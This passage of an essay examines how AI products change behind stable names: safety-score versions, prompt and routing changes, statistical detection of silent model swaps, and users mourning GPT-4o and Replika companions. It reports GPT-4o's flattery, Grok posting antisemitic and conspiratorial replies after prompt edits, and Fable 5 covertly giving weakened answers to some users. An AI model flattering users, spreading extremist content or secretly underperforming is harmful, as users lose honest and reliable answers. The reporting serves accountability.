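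In most of its safety tables, the card gives three columns for GPT-5.5 Instant: one without a label, presumably the launch version, one for May and one for June. Whether a newer model looks better or worse can depend on which column it is compared with. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the three versions kept to OpenAI's policy in 83.9%, 85.2% and 96.7% of their responses. The August Sol scored 90.1%, better than the launch version and worse than the June one. OpenAI compared it with the June version, which people had been using, and reported a statistically significant decline, although it saw no matching increase in bad answers when it tried the new model with users. The gore test has the same pattern, with 60.4% at launch, 82.7% in June and 76.5% for the August Sol.

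The health tables have only the unlabelled column. If it means the launch version, the reported gain of 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional was not measured against the model that ChatGPT's users had on 5 August. If it means the latest version, the same label stands for two different models within one document. The same ambiguity affects the announcement's claim that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new Sol than with "GPT‑5.5 Instant".

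Even the label "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" covers different settings and more than one set of weights. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the model's lowest effort setting and the capability tests at its highest. It ran the main tests for disallowed content without the additional safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The cybersecurity results come from a "near-final" checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended. OpenAI states that it added no training meant to improve hacking skills after that point, so the results are probably a good guide to the released model, although OpenAI did not release those exact weights.

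A score can also change while the model stays the same. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in its card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Someone comparing the figures from before and after that date, and knowing how often OpenAI updates its models, could easily have mistaken the correction for another model update.

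## Changes made without touching the weights: prompts, thinking time and routing

GPT-4o became flattering in April 2025 because its weights had changed, though an OpenAI employee blamed the system prompt. But a product's behavior often does change because of a new prompt, a shorter thinking time or a router. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of such changes, some planned and some accidental.

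### GPT-5.2 in January and February 2026

OpenAI offered GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT as Instant, for quick answers, and Thinking, for harder problems. On 22 January, it wrote a system prompt for Instant that was meant to make the model more conversational and better at suiting its tone to the context. The prompt changed only the default personality, and users could still pick another style in their settings.

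In January, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The change also shortened Extended by mistake. On 3 February OpenAI made another small cut to Standard "based on testing", and a day later it restored Extended. Subscribers who always used Extended therefore got the old amount of thinking back, while those who used Standard were left with two cuts. The weights presumably stayed the same throughout, since OpenAI describes only changes of setting.

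OpenAI says it bases these adjustments on ongoing experiments and tunes each model separately, so thinking times are not directly comparable across models. A label like "Extended" is an alias too, since OpenAI decides how much thinking it stands for at any given time.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as business software. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had bypassed the company's review process early that morning and changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person, but it promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing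 site GitHub and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025). On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, in which the company blamed a separate code update made late on 7 July. It said the update had unexpectedly added some old, discarded instructions to the ones Grok was following, and had run for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system and compare the results, and identified three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,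 and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to go along with extremist posts instead of refusing to respond.

Grok's old instructions came back because xAI had stopped using them but had not deleted them. Biologists call the return of a lost ancestral trait atavism, as when a whale is born with hind limbs. Outsiders had little chance of predicting the return of Grok's instructions. Willison found that the sentence about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published since May.

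The New York Times tried to measure how much the prompts mattered, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. It put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, adding system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. By the 11 July prompt, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

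This isolates the effect of the prompt only if the same model answered every time, and xAI was changing models that month. By mid-July it was also editing the prompt of a new model, Grok 4, which tended to search for Musk's or xAI's views when asked for its own opinion. Willison (2025) found that the new prompt instructed Grok 4 to rely on independent analysis. Even so, the Times result is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift a model's political opinions, some more easily than others.

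### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

A provider can use a router to change which model answers without changing the models themselves. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In the company's tests, these models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

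By the end of the month users had noticed the switching, and many were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models temporarily and message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that his description covered any sensitive or emotional topic, which is much broader than acute distress. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) reported that users could not turn the system off, and quoted one who said the model menu had become "UI theatre".

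Someone who had chosen GPT-4o and was writing about a death in the family could thus get one answer from GPT-4o, the next from GPT-5 and the one after that from GPT-4o again. On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, because it had just retrained GPT-5 Instant and now considered it as good as GPT-5 Thinking at such questions. Within a few weeks, the same message from a user who had selected GPT-4o could have gone to GPT-4o, a reasoning model or GPT-5 Instant, although OpenAI had not changed GPT-4o itself.

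By October 2026, choosing an option in some of ChatGPT's menus no longer guaranteed a particular model. OpenAI told users that month that one default preset in ChatGPT Work might give some subscribers GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limit

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners and lacks some of the safeguards that Anthropic put on Fable 5, the version for the general public. In cybersecurity tests Mythos 5 scored far higher than Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request for help with hacking. The user sees a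 notice when this happens.

Anthropic treated requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as with the infrastructure for training them, differently. Fable 5 itself answered these requests, but Anthropic limited how useful the answers would be and did not tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's original justification, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), was that recent models can speed up their own development.

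Critics objected within hours, some of them to the secrecy. The researcher Nathan Lambert complained that Anthropic had withdrawn his access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for such work while hindering everyone else.

Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy but kept the restriction. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. It called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall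 back to Opus 4.8 from that week.

Before the change, the model the user had chosen gave worse answers than it could have, and the user had no way of knowing. Afterwards a different model answered, and the user knew it. The correction therefore made the product more transparent, though the name became a less accurate guide to the weights.

By the autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* described a label on each such answer naming the model that wrote it. The substitute handles the rest of the conversation until the user switches back, though users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. Opus 5 takes over questions about biology, and Opus 4.8 takes over questions about attacking computer systems. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for later models, so telling users about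 a switch has become the company's normal practice.

### Anthropic's reports on worse answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline in quality that Claude users complained about in August 2025 to three faults in the systems that run the models. In one of these, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

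The other two faults affected how the system picks each next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

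Claude Code got worse again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the weights were unaffected. The changes did not apply to the API, so developers using it directly noticed nothing. The table shows what Opus 4.6 users got in Claude Code by default. "Effort" is Anthropic's term for how much the model thinks before it answers.

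| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Earlier reasoning repeatedly lost after a long break | Strict length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 4 March | high | no | no |
| 4 to 26 March | medium | no | no |
| 26 March to 7 April | medium | yes | no |
| 7 to 10 April | high | yes | no |
| 10 to 16 April | high | no | no |
| 16 to 20 April | high | no | yes |
| From 20 April | high | no | no |

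Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company explained the change in a message inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. It restored the high default after users said they preferred better answers.

The loss of reasoning came from a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save money, but instead cleared it at every turn after that. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

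The length limits were instructions to keep final answers to about 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic wrote them for the newer, wordier Opus 4.7, and several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After the complaints, it ran more tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The limits also affected Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since told its engineers to apply changes meant for one model only to that model.

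### What companies promise to keep fixed

Providers make firmer promises to developers than to users of their chat apps. When OpenAI cut the price of its model o3 in June 2025, its research manager Ted Sanders denied that the company had quantized it (stored the weights less precisely to save computing power). In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name in the API, except in the case of the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI employees have been more cautious about ChatGPT, where the company may edit a prompt, replace a tool, adjust the thinking time or run an A/B test without recording every small change in its changelog.

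Even the promise to developers has gaps, because Anthropic's snapshots do not fix the router, the sampling logic or the safety classifiers. Faults in routing and in picking words caused the trouble of August 2025, when some people got Thai characters in English answers. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated the classifier that screens biology questions sent to Fable 5, and such an update can change which model answers a biologist. A company could therefore keep its promise about the weights while its customers got different answers. Outsiders can test for this only by sending the same questions repeatedly.

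### The same weights or the same configuration?

If we count individuals by their weights, GPT-5.2 Thinking remained the same individual when OpenAI shortened its thinking time. A defender of this rule could compare the model to a hydrangea, which is the same plant whether it has blue flowers in acid soil or pink ones in alkaline soil. The Times test of Grok gives this view some support, because the prompts did not shift Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination in the same way as its answers on the economy. The weights are the most likely reason. Prompt changes are also easy to undo. Anthropic deleted its length limits in one release, whereas OpenAI could not remove GPT-4o's flattery with new instructions and had to restore older weights.

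But gardeners don't usually sell blue and pink hydrangeas as different plants, and Anthropic did release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as different products, because it considered one of them too dangerous for the public. If we count by weights, they are the same individual. Counting this way also leaves out choices that look a good deal like selection. OpenAI shortened thinking times after comparing how users responded, and Anthropic removed a passage from its prompt because the models did worse with it. If only weights count, the companies were merely adjusting the surroundings of an unchanged model, and neither choice belongs in a history of selection.

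Counting individuals by configuration includes all these changes, but also far too many others. Assuming each reversal in Claude Code restored the earlier state exactly, the table contains five configurations in under seven weeks for one model at its default settings, and it lists only the changes that did enough damage for Anthropic to investigate. Under this rule, a prompt that included the date would also create a new individual every day.

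It is also unclear how the rule applies to a router. If the configuration includes the router and every model it can call, then Fable 5 is one individual and Opus 4.8 is part of it. If the configuration is only whatever produced a particular answer, then a person chatting with GPT-4o who mentions a bereavement, and is routed to another model for that reply, talks to one individual, then another, then the first again. Both readings fit the definition of a configuration, but they give different counts for the same conversation.

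The companies could not have applied the rule at the time. OpenAI seems to have gone weeks without knowing that Extended had changed, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug that made Claude forgetful. This is an objection to using configurations for a running count, but it does not prove that they are the wrong individuals, since biologists regularly discover that what they took for one species is two.

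Some of the variants counted this way were accidents, including the shortened Extended setting, Claude Code's forgetfulness and the return of Grok's old instructions. In that respect they are closer to mutations than the planned updates are. The company responsible removed each one after finding the cause. Biologists call the removal of harmful variants purifying selection, and it keeps a population much as it was. Claude Code fits that description, because after seven weeks of changes, someone using Opus 4.6 at the default settings was back to February's configuration, as far as the three Claude Code changes go.

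## Detecting unannounced changes from outside: GPT-4 in 2023 and 189 API endpoints in 2025

Most of what the public knows about the changes to Claude Code and GPT-5.2 comes from the companies that made them. Outsiders can also look for changes by sending a model the same requests at different times and comparing the answers. A study that did this with GPT-4 went viral in the summer of 2023, and many people took it as proof that OpenAI's best model was getting worse.

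### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In the best-known task, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version left out the steps and answered only yes or no. It called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

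The first version of the study used only the 500 primes, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a test on which the right answer is always "yes" cannot distinguish skill at arithmetic from a tendency to say yes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On their account, a model gets its abilities from initial training, while post-training changes how it behaves, so the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of a loss of ability.

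This objection is weaker against the revised study, where always answering "prime" would have scored 50% and the March version scored 84%. But the study's composite numbers were easier than those in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and can be identified with a few easy divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all such numbers. Both results make sense if the March version identified many of the easy composites and labeled nearly everything else prime. Its written reasoning is consistent with this. For 16,450 it gave the fact that the number is even and stopped there, but for 19,997 it listed every prime it would have to try and then simply asserted that none of them divided the number.

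The June version had still lost something useful. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version scored 51.0% without the request and 51.1% with it. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back, and four-character answers don't show whether it would have. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working. The distinction between ability and behaviour also matters less for selection than it did in the 2023 dispute, because Lewontin's first condition lists behaviour among the ways individuals can differ.

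### Two snapshots behind one alias

People still cite the study as a case of silent change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered dropped from 52% to 10% "without any version change". But the two versions had different names, which OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) lists as gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613. It describes "gpt-4" as an alias for the latest version. On 13 June 2023 OpenAI announced that this alias would move to the new snapshot on 27 June. Chen and colleagues tested the two snapshots, which OpenAI promised not to change.

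OpenAI updated the "gpt-4" alias in place, with two weeks' notice. A developer who used the alias and missed the announcement would have seen one model change its behaviour overnight, while one who used the dated names could send the same question to both models on the same afternoon. OpenAI had planned to withdraw the March snapshot in September, but after hearing from customers it kept the snapshot available until at least June 2024. Both versions were available for about a year, so the argument from coexistence applies to them as it does to the two Sols of 2026.

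The fall from 52% to 10% also doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the June version had begun to add text around its code, and that the test checked only whether the whole answer ran as a program, not whether the code was correct.

Many of the complaints that made the study famous came from ChatGPT users, but the study tested models through the API. When OpenAI said in June 2023 that models do not change without notice, it mentioned only the API, as Willison (2023) observed.

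### Inferring a change from one token

To detect a silent update, an outsider has to show that the model behind an unchanged name has changed. One bad answer is not enough, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function, its code passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they thought pointed to a silent change. But they also found that some prompts passed in one run and failed in another with no sign of an update.

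The usual way to detect changes is to ask many questions many times, which quickly becomes expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports a much cheaper signal.

The system draws each next token, a word or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Some providers return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These numbers carry far more information than the token alone. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 25%, the model may well still choose it, but its log probability drops from −0.69 to −1.39.

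Chauvin and colleagues sent a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Even when nothing has changed, the log probabilities vary slightly from request to request, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore collected a set of replies from each of two periods and averaged the log probability of each token within each set. They then calculated

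S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in the replies, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second sets. S is thus the average distance between the two periods. To see whether a given S could be due to chance, they mixed all the replies together, split them at random into two groups, calculated S again, and repeated this many times. If random splits rarely produce an S as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

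The method was tested on five small open-weight models and 58 altered copies of each, made by training the model a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.915 at telling altered copies from originals, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. It could usually detect a single step of further training on a single conversation, but it did much worse at detecting training with LoRA, which takes less computing power and alters the weights far less. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 with this method and $332 with the algebra questions.

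### Thirty-seven suspected changes

An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's last 24 replies with the 24 before, or one day with the next. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

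| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. If the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure all served closed models and the rest served open ones, which fits the totals, the open models still changed more often, about 1.1 times per endpoint per year compared with about 0.3 for the closed ones. The estimate for closed models is based on only three changes. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events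 is probably slightly lower.

Open-weight models changed more, even though their weight files stay the same and anyone can download them to check. Most customers use a copy that a hosting company runs, and the company can compress the weights, replace its software or substitute another model without changing the name on its price list.

The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Because the researchers had no confirmation of any particular change, they call the changes "suspected".

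Even when the method correctly detects a change, it cannot identify the cause, because new weights, an edited system prompt and a different type of chip can all shift the probabilities. In one case at Chutes, the tokens in the replies changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the company had probably altered only the software that converts between tokens and text. Of the four questions about an update, the method gives good evidence about when the switch happened but almost none about who chose the new state, what it derived from or what the alternatives were.

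The method can also miss changes. A provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token, or recognise the one-letter prompt and keep the reply to it constant. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The zero in OpenAI's row is consistent with its promise to keep snapshots fixed, but the strict thresholds would also have hidden small changes.

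### Tests on generated text

When a provider returns only text, an outsider can compare the text. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights. They gave both the same prompts, collected several answers to each, and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers match more often within each group than between the two groups, the endpoint is probably serving something other than the published weights.

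In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints failed this test. Some of their answers were further from Meta's than a different model's would have been. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it was much worse at detecting weights stored at half the usual precision. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may therefore have been running a slightly altered model.

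Gao and colleagues could identify which endpoints differed from Meta's weights, whereas hourly monitoring shows only when an endpoint changes from its own recent behavior. If an endpoint served a compressed copy from its first day, comparing it with Meta's weights would reveal the difference, but hourly monitoring would detect nothing until the company changed the endpoint.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) made text-based tests much cheaper by using prompts for which a model has two almost equally probable first tokens. They set the system to always choose the most probable token. On such a prompt, the endpoint sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time. They proved that as the randomness of the choice approaches zero, tied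 prompts become ever more sensitive to changes, while all other prompts become useless for detecting them.

They stored a reference sample for each of 53 endpoints and compared new replies with it daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed. Together AI, which hosted one of them, had explained the change in its changelog. On 29 January 2026 it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. The old name still worked, so anyone counting models by name would have to treat the two as a single model that had changed.

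### Which system an evaluation was about

Because of such swaps, readers cannot tell which model a safety audit describes, just as they cannot tell which model the published scores of GPT-5.5 Instant describe. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "bound" if the name in it refers to the same configuration for everyone who relies on it. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the auditor tested.

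Ristea and Mavroudis checked whether OpenAI's own labels could tie a claim about a model to a specific version. OpenAI's older API returned a code with each answer, which OpenAI described as identifying the "backend configuration". Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these codes, always using the same prompt and settings. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different codes in two months, and each of the six model names they tested returned at least 37.

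The codes show that something in OpenAI's systems varied, but not that the answers did. Chauvin and Le Merrer's monitoring found no change in the log probabilities of the same snapshot between June and December 2025. The two results cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest how much the count of configurations can depend on the evidence. Counting by OpenAI's codes would give 129 configurations in two months, while relying on the monitoring would give one in six months.

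Ristea and Mavroudis propose that providers run models inside protected hardware that signs each answer and certifies which weights and settings produced it. Customers could then check whether anything had changed, without seeing the weights. But this requires the provider to cooperate, and the equipment does not yet exist at the necessary scale. The alternative is testing from outside, as in the studies above, but a provider that knows the test questions can train a new version to give the same answers as the old one.

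### A chain of undetectable changes

One might propose using such tests to count individuals too, treating two versions as the same individual if no test can tell them apart. This rule would be convenient because it would let us ignore trivial adjustments and seems to require no philosophical argument.

But if A is the same individual as B, and B is the same individual as C, then A is the same individual as C. Being indistinguishable by a test does not work this way. Suppose a provider retrains a model slightly every night, so that each log probability in its replies to "x" keeps moving in the same direction, by 0.1 a night on average. From one day to the next S is about 0.1, far below the monitoring study's threshold of 1.0. The study's other condition would also miss the drift, because S stays steady and never rises above its recent average. Yet between day 1 and day 31 S is about 3.0,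 so comparing those two days directly would reveal the change. The rule therefore implies that the day 1 and day 31 versions are the same individual, because every link in the chain holds, and also that they are not, because the test distinguishes them.

A more sensitive test does not help, because the provider can take smaller steps. Comparing every day with a fixed reference, as the 2026 method does, detects the drift, but the date of the reported change then depends on when the auditor started. An auditor who took the reference on day 1 would report a new individual on day 12, while one who took it on day 6 would report it on day 17. In between, they would disagree about whether the model was still the old one.

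The philosopher Thomas Reid used a chain like this in 1785 against John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. In his example, an old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. A common repair is to accept an unbroken chain of memories as enough, even if no memory directly links its ends.

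The same repair would work for models. Two versions would be one individual if a series of undetectable steps led from one to the other, which is close to counting by lineage. This removes the contradiction, but it makes identity depend on how fast the model changes. A provider that turned Mistral-7B into something quite different through undetectable changes over a thousand nights would have one individual throughout. Making the same change in one night would produce a second individual, even though a user returning after three years would find exactly the same product in both cases.

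The remaining option is to require identical behaviour, whether or not anyone can detect a difference. Gao and colleagues define equality this way, as the same probabilities for every answer to every prompt. Under this definition, if version A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Sampling can show that two versions differ but can't prove that they are identical, so the number of individuals would always be uncertain. The rule would also count one individual where two companies run the same weights on identical machines. And it would count a new individual whenever a company installed chips that round numbers differently, though no user could have noticed.

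## Replika in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025: users who treated an update as a loss

In February 2023, an update changed Replika, an app that gives each customer a chatbot companion. Users noticed without the careful statistics that outsiders need to detect that a host has compressed a model's weights, and some described the update as losing someone they knew. ChatGPT users said similar things in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

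### Replika's companions change overnight

Replika's users name their companion, design its appearance and choose its role, such as friend, mentor or spouse. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and considered himself married to it. In early February, Lily Rose began to rebuff him. Replika had ended erotic roleplay, and its chatbots now answered sexual suggestions with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

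Butterworth called his Replika, Lily Rose, "a shell of her former self". Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his Replika, and also that "the person I knew is gone". McCarroll thus described his Replika both as the same individual, now damaged, and as someone who no longer existed.

Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and that the company had never promised adult content. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, said the company had embraced adult content once it realised that such content could bring in subscriptions, which Kuyda disputed. According to Motherboard, some users complained in 2021 that their companions had begun making sexual advances even after they said they weren't interested.

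In late March, Kuyda let users who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* quotes her as saying that the only way to make up for the loss was "to give them their partners back exactly the way they were". It is less clear whether the restored version allowed erotic roleplay. Motherboard and Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported that it did. Business Insider first reported the same, then published a correction after the company said it would not support any erotic content.

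The accounts also don't make clear which part of the product changed. Motherboard describes new filters, which would not change the weights, but Kuyda offered users the "conversational models from January", which suggests different weights. Neither filters nor weights would identify Lily Rose, since Replika had 2 million users who presumably shared a small number of models. Lily Rose differed from other Replikas by having its own name, avatar, settings and three years of messages with one man in Denver.

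### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began removing eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, as it rolled out GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5. Conversations begun with GPT-4o then opened in GPT-5.

The next day Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would come back for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

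OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice. In May 2026, it gave 90 days' notice for o3. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes a last exception for organisations that had built custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

| Period | Who could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Until 7 August 2025 | Free and paying users; it was the default for most |
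| From 7 August, as GPT-5 reached each account | Nobody |
| From shortly after 8 August | Subscribers who switched on a setting for older models |
| 12 August 2025 to 13 February 2026 | All paying users |
| 13 February to 3 April 2026 | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, inside custom GPTs only |
| After 3 April 2026 | Nobody |

ChatGPT's voice mode and image generator had also been called GPT-4o. OpenAI told users it would keep both, since each used "a similar base model" but was "ultimately a different model" from the one it was retiring. So some people mourned GPT-4o while others kept talking to a closely related model in voice mode.

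### What people complained about

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them by theme. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Lai also cites a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

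The posts came from 381 accounts that all used a slogan for keeping the model, so the percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT's users in general. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice was a key factor in turning private grievances into a campaign about rights. The evidence is an association between two kinds of wording in the same posts, which Lai acknowledges elsewhere cannot show cause.

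*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined 1,332 Reddit complaints about GPT-5 from the week after its release and found some emotional engagement with the chatbot in at least 406 of them, or 30.5%. By comparison, it cites an estimate that such engagement makes up 1.8% of ChatGPT use overall. People who used ChatGPT for company or support were therefore far more likely to complain, although most complaints showed no sign of such use.

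Many people were also angry about how OpenAI had handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the Keep4o movement by theme. About 8,500 described experiences with GPT-4o, and about 8,800 dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

### The study in *Nature Human Behaviour*

De Freitas and colleagues compared the two events in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study is a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people before and after a change that they did not cause. The researchers could not have randomly chosen whose companion would change, but Replika and OpenAI had each changed a product for almost everyone at once.

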